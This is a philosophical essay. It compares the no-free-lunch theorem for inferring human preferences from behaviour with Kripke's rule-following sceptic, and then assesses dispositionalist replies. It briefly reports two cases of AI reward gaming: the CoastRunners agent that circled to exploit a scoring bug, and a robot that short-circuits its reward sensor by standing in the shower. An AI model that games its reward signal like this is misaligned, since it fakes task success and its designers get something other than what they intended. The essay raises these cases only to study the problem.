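# The no-free-lunch theorem for inferring preferences, read as a rule-following problem

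## Behaviour, goals and mistakes

According to the no-free-lunch theorem for inferring preferences, even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not determine what they value unless the observer assumes something about how they err. The AI researchers Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Saul Kripke had raised a similar difficulty about language in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he argued that a speaker's dispositions to use a word do not determine what the speaker means by it, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Kripke's argument casts doubt on whether there is any fact about what people mean, whereas the theorem is about whether a machine could find out what people want by observing them.

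*Rule Following* (Yamada, 2010) gives an everyday example that contains most of what both arguments need. A woman is supposed to take a pill every six hours, but her watch runs fast, so she takes one every five. Each pill is a mistake if the goal is to take one every six hours, but on time if the goal is to take one every five. Someone who sees only when she takes the pills can't tell whether she is following a five-hour schedule well or a six-hour schedule badly.

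### Policies, reward functions and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their model of the world consists of states (the situations a person can be in), the actions open to the person, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. For the woman with the watch, a state could consist of the number of hours since her last pill and the time the watch shows. Her two actions are taking a pill and waiting.

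A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation it could face, including those that never arise. A diary of the woman's pills, however long, therefore records only part of her policy. The rest includes what she would do if she had a different watch or had lost hers. In symbols, a policy π is a function that takes a state and returns an action. If the past affects what she does, the modeller includes it in the state.

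A reward function R represents what the agent values by giving each action in each situation a number, which in this model is between −1 and 1. If someone values taking a pill every six hours, R is high for taking one six hours after the last and low for taking one after five. R contains no information about whether she will manage to take her pills on time.

A planner, p, is a function from reward functions to policies. It represents all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias. One planner returns, for any reward function, the policy that collects the most reward. Another returns the policy that would collect the most reward if the watch kept good time. A planner p applied to a reward function R gives a policy π, written p(R) = π, and only π can be observed in behaviour.

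The two readings of the woman's pills are then two ways of filling in p and R. Either R favours six hours and p is the planner that goes by the fast watch, or R favours five hours and p makes no errors. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the watch stays fast. Even a new, accurate watch would not prove which goal she had. If she then moved to six hours, nearly everyone would conclude that six had been the goal all along, but an observer could still insist on five by changing the planner to one that achieves the goal with the old watch and misses it with an accurate one. That planner would be far-fetched, but it would fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the range of such combinations of p and R that fit the same behaviour.

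### Working back from behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, often a simple hand-written one, and looks for a policy that scores well on it. Hand-written rewards can encourage behaviour the programmer didn't intend. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

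Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Researchers often prefer it to imitation when they want a machine to outperform the person it learns from, or to cope in surroundings new to that person. A machine that imitated the woman with the watch would hand her a pill every five hours, whereas one that had learned she wanted a pill every six hours could correct her error.

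To infer goals from actions, the program needs a model of how goals lead to actions. Early methods looked for the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives, in effect treating the person as an expert. A later approach, which has mostly replaced them, treats the person as noisily rational. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value, so good actions are likely and very bad ones very rare. This model can handle occasional slips but, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, repeated mistakes mislead it. People do repeat mistakes, through forgetfulness, loss aversion or a false belief they never think to check. The woman's fast watch makes her take every pill early. With each pill, a program that modelled mistakes as random would assign a higher probability to her wanting one every five hours.

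Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an observer who knows the person's whole policy and how the world works. This observer can already predict everything the person will do, so watching longer would teach them nothing new. The remaining task is to divide the policy into something the person wants and a way of pursuing it.

### According with a rule and following it

Philosophers have discussed cases like the woman's in terms of rules. She follows the rule "Take a pill every six hours" even though she keeps breaking it, because following a rule is different from acting in accord with it.

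To act in accord with a rule is to do what the rule requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who writes out the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is to add 2, continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with it and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not.

Yamada observes that any action a person takes conforms to infinitely many rules, because any condition that holds at the time can serve as the "if" part of a rule. People who sweat in the heat conform to the rule "sweat when hot", but nobody supposes that they are following it. By contrast, an employee who changes a password every three months because the company requires it is following a rule.

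*Epistemic Rules* (Boghossian 2008) argues that conforming to a rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for following it. People's behaviour fits infinitely many rules, and it would be absurd to credit them with following every one. Someone can also follow the rule "if C, do A" without conforming to it, since they may fail to recognise that C holds, or may recognise it, try to do A and fail. The woman makes the first kind of mistake, because she is wrong about when the six hours are up.

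Boghossian illustrates the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it with the rule of answering at once any email that calls for an answer. A person who replies at once is following this rule if they have accepted it and their acceptance is their reason for replying. If a malicious scientist had programmed the person's brain to reply on receipt, the replies would match the rule just as well, but the person would not be following it. Similarly, a calculator has an internal mechanism that explains why it produces sums, but it is not following a rule because it does not act for reasons. The rule does not have to be a good one. Gamblers who bet on black after a long run of reds, on the principle that black is due, are following a rule that makes sense of the bet without justifying it.

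A disposition is what someone or something would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. A sugar cube that never leaves its box is still disposed to dissolve in water. People have dispositions to use words in certain ways, and these cover cases that never come up, which bare behaviour does not. But Hlobil argues in *Intrinsic Responsibility for Rule-Following* that being disposed to act in accordance with a rule does not amount to following it either, because a person can have the disposition for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. To follow a rule, a person has to be guided by it in some way. Philosophers disagree about whether more carefully selected dispositions could amount to such guidance, and Yamada thinks they could.

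Meaning something by a word resembles following a rule. If a speaker means blue by "blue", the word applies correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato, whatever the speaker happens to call them. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) writes that it is a familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, and that it is not obvious how a disposition could provide them. A disposition to use a word in some way implies at most that the speaker will use it that way, not that the speaker should. The notion of accord also applies to desires. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person desires a particular brand of cigar, and smoking that brand accords with the desire while smoking a different one does not.

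### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke presented his argument as Wittgenstein's, or at least as Wittgenstein's argument had struck him, and did not claim it as his own view. Most early commentators thought he had misread Wittgenstein. Verheggen recounts in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that philosophers soon began to discuss the problem separately from the dispute over his reading. They still have no agreed answer to the problem.

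It starts from a sum. Suppose that a speaker has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (For everyone there is some number large enough to play this part.) Faced with 68 + 57, the speaker answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5. The sceptic has no quarrel with arithmetic and agrees that 68 and 57 sum to 125. The complaint is that the speaker has never used "plus", or the sign "+", to mean addition. What the speaker meant was another function, which Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus" for short. With ⊕ as its sign, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* reproduces his definition:

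x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every answer that the speaker has given so far is correct for both functions, but the functions give different answers for 68 + 57. The answer 125 is right if the speaker meant plus and intends to go on using the sign as before, but it is a mistake if the speaker meant quus. The mistake would be understandable, since the two functions agree for small numbers.

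Kripke chose arithmetic because rules are easiest to see there, but he also gives an example with furniture. A "tabair" is a table anywhere except at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. A speaker who has never seen a table there has so far applied the word "table" only to things that are also tabairs. What makes it true that the speaker meant table rather than tabair?

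Nobody believes the sceptic, and Kripke calls the proposal "absolutely wild". But it involves no contradiction, so if it is false, some fact about the speaker must make it false. The natural reply is that the speaker learned a general method, not a list of answers. The method for adding x and y is to count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic then asks what the speaker meant by "count", which the speaker has also applied only finitely many times. Perhaps it too had a deviant meaning that those uses did not reveal.

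Kripke's sceptic lets the speaker cite any fact about their behaviour or their mind. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, describes a speaker with total recall of everything they have ever done, said, thought, felt or dreamed. Older kinds of scepticism, such as those about induction or other minds, claim that human powers of finding out are too limited, whereas this sceptic grants the speaker those powers. On Wright's reconstruction, if a fact about meaning has to lie in the speaker's behaviour or mental history, and a speaker with perfect access to both still cannot identify it, then there never was such a fact. Most commentators therefore take the problem to concern what could make it true that the speaker meant plus, and regard the talk of knowing and justifying as a dramatic device. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees and, as Verheggen reports her reading,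 holds that the problem starts with the speaker's inability to know that 125 is the right way to go on.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the person's whole policy, and Kripke's speaker has forgotten nothing, yet more data of the same kind would not obviously settle the question in either case. People ordinarily settle such questions by treating some behaviour as a mistake, perhaps because the person's watch was fast or the speaker forgot to carry a digit. But calling something a mistake requires a standard that it fails to meet. If that standard has to be inferred from behaviour, and behaviour contains mistakes, what separates the standard from the mistakes?

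## What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer cannot tell them apart from behaviour, even if the observer knows the person's whole policy. The proof takes one line because the result follows almost directly from the definitions.

### The formal setting

The world model is ⟨S, A, T, ŝ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the finite set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and ŝ is the person's starting state. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually add a reward for each step and call the result a Markov decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the reward out because the observer has to find it.

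Rewards lie between −1 and 1, as before. Policies are deterministic, so the person always does the same thing in the same state, although a modeller can imitate random behaviour with pseudo-random policies. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

Every compatible pair predicts exactly the actions in π, so no further observation could favour one over another.

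Any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner, even if no brain could carry it out or its output doesn't depend on the reward function.

### Any reward function fits

The important half of Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

So even a reward function that favours never taking a pill fits the behaviour of the woman with the fast watch, as the six-hour and five-hour ones do.

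The other half of the theorem starts from the planner. For every planner p, and every policy π that p returns for at least one reward function, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π. This is true by definition, but it shows how little an observer can learn about the planner from behaviour. Observing π rules out only planners that never return π, such as one that makes the woman refuse every pill whatever she wants. In the blog post *reward learning summary*, Armstrong concludes that an observer can't learn about the reward without assuming something about the planner, or about the planner without assuming something about the reward.

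### Three pairs built from the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs from the policy alone. They call these pairs degenerate, and each amounts to a single explanation of everything the person does.

The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), describes the person as wanting nothing. Its reward function gives every action in every state a reward of zero. Its planner, p_π, is the one from the proof, which returns π for every reward function, so p_π(0) = π and the pair is compatible.

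According to the greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), the person wants to do exactly what they do. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state:

p_g(R)(s) = argmax_a R(s, a)

The reward function R_π comes straight from the policy:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

In each state, only the person's actual action has a reward of 1, so the greedy planner picks that action, and p_g(R_π) = π. The person collects the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so acting greedily never rules out a larger reward later. A perfectly rational planner would therefore produce the same behaviour from R_π.

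According to the anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), the person wants the opposite of everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −R_π, the minus signs cancel:

−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π

The same move works on any compatible pair. If (p, R) fits the person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), so every sensible account of someone's values has a counterpart in which they try to avoid the things they value and always fail. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, because a short program can build them.

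### A working day

Suppose that a day has two states, morning and evening, and that in each of them a person can work or rest. Evening follows morning whatever the person does, and then the day ends. This person works in the morning and rests in the evening. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, and by Theorem 1 any four numbers between −1 and 1 are compatible with the person's behaviour. R_π is the following choice:

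| | Work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | 0 |
| Evening | 0 | 1 |

Regret is the reward that someone loses by following their policy instead of the best one. If V is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect, and V* is the total for the best policy, then

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

Under the indifferent pair, every possible day is worth 0, so the person's regret is 0. Under the greedy pair, the person collects 1 in the morning and 1 in the evening. No other day is worth more than 2, so the regret is again 0.

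The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs in the table. Working in the morning now costs the person 1, and so does resting in the evening, for a total of −2. Resting in the morning and working in the evening would have brought 0. The regret is 0 − (−2) = 2, or 1 at each step. (Armstrong and Mindermann give it as −1 at each step, but by their own definition regret can't be negative.)

An ordinary account of the same day might be that the person wants to work in the evening too but is too tired. Its reward function gives 1 for working and 0 for resting, in both states. Its planner picks the better action in the morning and always rests in the evening. The person collects 1 out of a possible 2, so the regret is 1.

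| What the person wants | Regret over the day | What a helper maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (indifferent pair) | 0 | Anything at all |
| Exactly what they do (greedy pair) | 0 | Keep the day as it is |
| The opposite of what they do (anti-greedy pair) | 2 | Have them rest in the morning and work in the evening |
| To work all day, but they get tired | 1 | Get them working in the evening too |

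All four accounts predict the same behaviour on any given day. They differ only in what they imply about helping the person, so learning to predict the person perfectly would not show an AI which help to give.

### How badly a helper can do

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a helper that doesn't know the right reward function could at least limit the damage. They answer with a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a related problem, in which a machine's reward signal might be faulty.

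Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot does badly by staying in the shower if the shower reading is false, and by baking cakes instead if the cake reading is false and the shower reading is correct. When any relation between true and observed reward is possible, the robot cannot know what to do.

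Armstrong and Mindermann put the person's behaviour in the place of the faulty signal. What the observer sees is a possibly corrupted version of the best policy for the person's true reward function. If π is now the policy that the helper follows, the bound is

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

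The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so the mirror image of R is 1 − R. With rewards between −1 and 1, it is −R. For any R, let M be the highest total reward a policy could collect under R, m the lowest, and V the total the helper collects. If R is the true reward function, the helper's regret is M − V. If −R is, the best possible total is −m and the helper collects −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

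In the working-day example, suppose the helper makes both of the day's decisions. The largest possible regret is 4, because the best day could be worth 2 and the worst −2. By the bound, no helper can guarantee a regret below 2. A helper with a fixed plan can't guarantee even 2, since the true reward function might give −1 to everything in its plan and 1 to everything else, for a regret of 4. Tossing a coin for each decision brings the worst case down to exactly 2. The safest course for a helper that knows nothing about the reward function is therefore to act at random.

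The bound is for the worst case over all possible reward functions, including bizarre ones. It doesn't show that a helper with reasonable expectations about people would do badly. Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem "not surprising", because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They then assume some connection, for instance that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise find their result unsurprising if one assumes nothing about the planner.

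### Two older ambiguities

Ng and Russell had already pointed out in 2000 that behaviour doesn't single out one reward function, even for someone who never makes a mistake. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds and argue that neither is very serious.

Amin and Singh call one kind of unidentifiability representational. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give an agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1. They also set aside constant reward functions, because every policy is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything, and so no experiment can rule out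 such indifference.

The other kind is experimental, and comes from watching a person in too few environments. Even if the person in the working-day example never errs, an observer can't tell from their routine whether the morning's work matters more to them than the evening's rest. The observer could find out by changing the world so that the person had to choose between them. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward function as fully as anyone could, using a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

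Their proof requires the person to act optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that requirement, which introduces a third kind of ambiguity that experiments may not remove. A person who gives up the morning's work may value rest more, or may have misunderstood the choice. Each new environment reveals more of the person's policy, but for any reward function, some planner will still produce that fuller policy from it. This ambiguity is also worse than rescaling, because replacing R with −R reverses the order of the person's preferences, which rescaling preserves.

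Choosing a planner would not remove the older ambiguities. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that under most models of how reward leads to behaviour, several reward functions still fit each policy, because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

### What restricting the planner achieves

Theorem 1 lets any function count as a planner, and an obvious response is to be stricter. The planner in its proof returns the same policy whatever the person wants, so it arguably isn't planning. Readers raised this objection in the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's blog post about the same result. One commenter argued that picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing oneself was enough to reject the indifferent and anti-rational accounts, and that plenty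 of natural assumptions would narrow the field further. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints would eliminate the degenerate pairs on the list, but doubted that they would leave a safe or reasonable reward function, because too many other candidates would remain and nobody had stated the natural assumptions in enough detail to make the method work.

A suggestion in the comments on *reward learning summary* shows how a single constraint can fail to rule out a degenerate reward function. The commenter proposed giving more weight to planners that would earn a high reward for a randomly chosen reward function, arguing that evolution favours effective planners. This would count heavily against the anti-greedy planner and somewhat against the indifferent one, but a perfectly rational planner would get the most weight. That planner is compatible with the person's behaviour when paired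 with R_π, and the pair implies that the person has no biases for the helper to correct.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a more exact restriction. They learn from several imperfect people at once, given an upper limit on how far each falls short of the ideal policy, and keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the people vary enough, the ideal policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward function, even if nobody in the group comes close to following it.

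This guarantee holds only if the limits, which are assumptions about the planner, are correct. Kim and colleagues measure shortfalls on a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 excludes nothing and Theorem 1 applies again. Rescaling a reward function can also change whether it is excluded. In the working-day example, a limit of 1 on the person's regret would exclude −R_π, which has a regret of 2, but would allow the same reward function with every number halved. Kim and colleagues prevent this by requiring the rewards to add up to 1. Constant reward functions still pass, because regret under them is always zero, and the researchers need further conditions to deal with them.

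Most applied work makes the stronger assumption that people choose rationally. Rawat and Rust (2026) trace its use in machine learning and econometrics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption can be very useful. One project they describe used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

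Their survey also contains a realistic pair of rival accounts of the same behaviour. Both fields use the exponential formula of the noisily rational model, which Armstrong and Mindermann interpret as describing people who make random mistakes. In the economic models, people always choose what is best given their passing tastes, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see those tastes. Suppose a driver takes the slower road one day in ten. This is a mistake on the first account, while on the second the driver wanted a change. The formula fits both, but a navigation system that prevented the detour would help the driver only if the first account were true.

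The theorem is also limited to behaviour. A policy specifies what a person would do but not how they decide to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, in an appendix about a poker player, that the details of someone's reasoning might reveal preferences that their actions don't. The blog post opens by claiming that "Humans have no values… nor do any agent", unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which leaves open whether there is a fact about what someone values that their policy doesn't determine.

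Evidence from outside the behaviour can also help. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour alone is not enough, and train a program on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the behaviour was meant to achieve. The program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the planner. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. The method needs training examples whose rewards are already known, and it assumes that people express their goals in new cases as they did in those examples.

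### Hume and normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that we cannot derive what ought to be from premises that are only about what is. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

The comparison fits the form of the argument, since in both cases the conclusion needs a premise that the evidence doesn't supply, but it fits the content less well. Whether the woman with the watch wants a pill every six hours seems to be a question of fact about her, and people can want things they ought not to have. An "ought" clearly comes in only when someone decides that a machine should pursue what she wants.

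They also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy π, an observer has to consider every planner that might have connected them:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

In their setting, P(π | R, p) is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total probability of the planners that lead from R to π, and it is undefined without the probabilities P(p). In the working-day example, most people would prefer the explanation that the person gets tired to the explanation that the person does the opposite of everything they want, because most people already believe that tiredness is common and systematic self-defeat is rare. They could not have learned that from this person's policy.

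Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They concern the reward function, the planner or both, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

The term covers different kinds of assumptions. One is that people have less energy in the evening, which is a claim about human bodies that a physiologist could test. Another is that someone who rests when tired has failed to do what they really want, rather than sensibly wanting something else by then. This second assumption is about which of the person's inclinations to count. The interpretation that the person would like to work all day depends on both.

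## Kripke's error objection and the appeal to normal conditions

The obvious answer to Kripke's sceptic appeals to what the speaker was disposed to say. Nobody had asked for 68 + 57 before, but if anyone had, the speaker would have answered 125, not 5. That disposition fits only plus, even though the speaker's past answers fit both plus and quus.

Dispositionalism turns this answer into a theory of meaning. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke’s Skeptic*, quotes the version that Kripke had heard from others. On this version, a speaker means addition by "+" if the speaker is disposed, when asked for any sum x + y, to answer with the sum of x and y. A speaker who means quaddition is disposed to answer with the result of quadding. If d(x, y) is the answer that a speaker is disposed to give, then the speaker means the function f when

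d(x, y) = f(x, y) for all x and y

The same idea covers other words, including predicates. In Boghossian's formulation, a speaker means a property by a word if the speaker is disposed to apply the word to things that have the property. Causal theories, which explain what a word means by what causes people to use it, are dispositional in this sense, so if dispositionalism fails, many of the most influential modern accounts of meaning fail too.

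### The speaker who never carries

A shopkeeper adds up bills in columns but never carries. For 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8 of 18 and drops the 1. Then he adds 1 and 1 and answers 28. He does this every time, even when he is sober, rested and confident. He gets a sum right when no column comes to more than 9, and the final column meets that condition for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Most people would say that he means addition by "+" and is bad at it.

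Kripke's error objection then runs as follows:

1. The shopkeeper means addition by "+".
2. He is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19.
3. If dispositionalism is true, he means the function whose values he is disposed to give.
4. Addition gives 38 for 19 and 19, so it is not that function.
5. If dispositionalism is true, he therefore does not mean addition. But he does, so dispositionalism is false.

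The function that fits the shopkeeper's answers is no-carry addition, which adds each column and keeps only the last digit of each sum. Its value for 19 and 19 is 28, so dispositionalism implies that he is doing no-carry addition without error.

Boghossian finds two faults in the theory. First, it gets meanings wrong. Someone who mistakes a horsey-looking cow for a horse on a dark night is disposed to call that cow "horse", so the theory implies that "horse" means "horse or cow". Second, it leaves no room for error, because if people mean whatever they are disposed to say, nobody can be disposed to say something false by mistake. Boghossian recalls Wittgenstein's remark that if whatever seems right to someone is right, it makes no sense to talk of being right.

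A dispositionalist could deny the first premise and insist that the shopkeeper does mean no-carry addition, which isn't absurd for someone so consistent. But the theory requires a match on every sum, and nobody gets every sum right. *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (Kowalenko 2008) cites one experiment in which young adults got about 1 per cent of single-digit sums wrong, and another in which people got 28 per cent of problems with three two-digit numbers wrong. If meaning addition requires a disposition to give the right answer every time, then none of these people meant addition.

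### Which answers are the mistakes?

The natural repair, which says that the shopkeeper means whatever function he computes when he isn't making a mistake, is circular. It is supposed to explain which function he means, but an observer has to know that already to tell which of his answers are mistakes. If he means addition, 38 is correct and 28 is a mistake, and if he means no-carry addition, it is the other way round.

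The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arithmetical correctness, such as the undisputed fact that 19 and 19 make 38, from "meta-linguistic" correctness, which depends on the function the speaker intends "+" to stand for. When people forget to carry a digit, we usually still take them to mean addition, and that is why we call the answer wrong. The everyday notion of a slip therefore can't explain what meaning addition is.

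Kripke found the same circularity in the claim that a speaker would give the sum if nothing went wrong. He accepted the claim but held that it "presupposes a prior notion of my having an intention to mean one function" rather than another. If nothing went wrong, someone who meant quaddition would answer 5 to 68 + 57.

### Finitude and normativity

Kripke has two more objections to dispositionalism, and they need different answers. The finitude objection is that people have no dispositions at all for numbers too large to take in during a lifetime. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers, as Kripke proposes in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The normativity objection, already mentioned, is that dispositions concern what a speaker will answer, not what the speaker should answer. Imaginary speakers show that the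 error, finitude and normativity objections are distinct. An immortal with unlimited memory who never carried when adding would raise the problem of error without the problem of finitude, and a mortal who never made mistakes would do the reverse. An immortal with unlimited memory who never made mistakes would always give the sum, but Kripke could still ask what made it the answer the speaker ought to give.

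### Counting only normal conditions

The main reply to the error objection is that only a speaker's dispositions under normal conditions determine what they mean. On this view, a speaker who answers "68 plus 57" with 125 when sober and 5 when drunk means addition by "plus", because the drunken answers don't count.

Boghossian states what a theorist would have to provide. For a speaker S and a concept R, there must be conditions O such that

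if O holds, then S judges that x is R only if x is R

The conditions have to exclude every mistake, since any mistake made under them would become part of the meaning. The theorist also has to describe them without mentioning meanings or the contents of beliefs, because the theory is supposed to explain how words and thoughts get their content. Kripke thought "a little experimentation" would show that the attempt is futile. Boghossian considers this too quick and argues that the two requirements conflict.

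Suppose normal conditions are that the shopkeeper is awake, sober and unhurried, with a pencil and plenty of paper. This description doesn't mention meaning, but he still answers 28, so the conditions don't rule out no-carry addition and even favour it. Suppose instead that normal conditions are those in which he carries whenever he should. These conditions exclude 28, but only by assuming that he means addition. A theorist who assumed that he meant no-carry addition could exclude 38 in the same way.

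Several philosophers have tried to find conditions that avoid both problems. Fred Dretske proposed the conditions under which the speaker learned the word. But if the shopkeeper's first lessons contained only sums like 12 + 34, his answers in them fit both functions. Others appeal to evolution and count conditions as normal when a person's cognitive mechanisms work as they evolved to. This may help with eyesight, but people have not been adding in columns long enough for evolution to have determined much about carrying.

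Another proposal is to count a disposition as correct if it agrees with those of the speaker's community. This handles the shopkeeper's case, since other people would correct him. Boghossian replies that many mistakes are systematic. If one person takes the cow for a horse in the dark, 17,000 people with similar eyes will too, so on this proposal the community's word will also mean "horse or cow".

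Boghossian argues more generally that almost anything can lead a person to almost any belief, given suitable background beliefs. A person who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, may think it is a magpie because they believe that magpies look like that, that there are no other birds nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Conditions that guaranteed correct judgements about magpies would have to exclude every belief that could cause a mistake, and there may be infinitely many.

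Suppose the shopkeeper never carries because he thinks the little 1 his teacher wrote above the tens column was only a mark showing that the units were finished. Nothing is wrong with his brain, and rest or better light won't change his mind. A theorist can exclude his false belief from normal conditions only by saying what it is about, which requires an account of what makes a belief a belief about carrying. Boghossian argues that a theory that already had such an account would not need normal conditions.

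This argument applies to theories that try to explain all content in terms of something else. A theorist who took the contents of beliefs for granted and wanted to explain only how the sign "+" gets its meaning could exclude the shopkeeper's false belief without circularity. The sceptic would then ask what makes it true that the shopkeeper has that belief and not a quus-like variant of it.

### Warren's stable dispositions

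In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), Jared Warren tries to describe normal conditions without mentioning correct answers. Berg sets out and criticises Warren's account in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (2025).

Warren calls a situation normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with their general cognitive functioning. He decides what counts as interference by looking at the situations in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Oxygen, for example, affects how well people calculate, but it doesn't interfere, because human brains evolved with it. A disposition is general if the speaker acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of a given kind. An answer is stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as the speaker makes more independent attempts. A speaker means addition by "+" if the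 disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable across normal situations.

Warren's account answers the error objection for errors that are rare or have an outside cause. In Warren's example, a speaker forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum. The speaker has a stable disposition to carry at that step in normal situations, so the result is a mistaken sum and not a correct answer for some other function. The original dispositionalism could not draw this distinction, and the account draws it without assuming that the speaker means addition.

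The shopkeeper's disposition to answer 28 is general and stable, and he has it in normal situations, so on Warren's account he means no-carry addition. Warren could accept this, but Berg gives an example in which the corresponding conclusion is harder to accept. A speaker who can't tell elms from beeches calls both "elms", but knows that they are different trees and that the word names only one of them. By Warren's conditions, the speaker means "elm or beech" by "elm", even though the speaker would deny it. If the speaker instead used "elm" and "beech" at random, there would be no general disposition, and Warren's account would imply that the speaker meant nothing by either word.

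Warren grants that normal situations may not exclude all errors, because "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg asks by what standard the resulting answers could be errors if dispositions in normal situations fix the meaning. Warren has a partial reply, since a rare wrong answer can be an error relative to the speaker's other answers to the same question. But a factor that interfered every time would affect those other answers too, making the wrong answer the stable one.

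Berg's deeper complaint is that dispositionalists try to filter out errors when they should explain what makes an answer an error rather than a correct use of another function. Suppose a speaker almost always answers 4 to 2 + 2 and once answers 9. Warren counts the 9 as a slip. But the speaker could have meant by "+", just that once, a function that gives 9 for 2 and 2, as someone who usually uses "bank" for a financial institution may occasionally mean the side of a river. Warren groups the answers by the form of the question, and so assumes that "+" has the same meaning each time.

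The sceptic can also describe a speaker who means quaddition but is confused about it, and so always wrongly answers 125 to 68 + 57. This speaker has exactly the dispositions of a competent adder, so Warren's conditions don't distinguish the two. Warren can fairly reply that there is no difference between them, because meaning addition consists in having these stable dispositions. Asking for a further difference would be like asking for a liquid with all the chemistry of water that still wasn't water. But this reply is credible only if the theory gives the right results in clear cases, and the speaker who can't tell elms from beeches is a fairly clear case.

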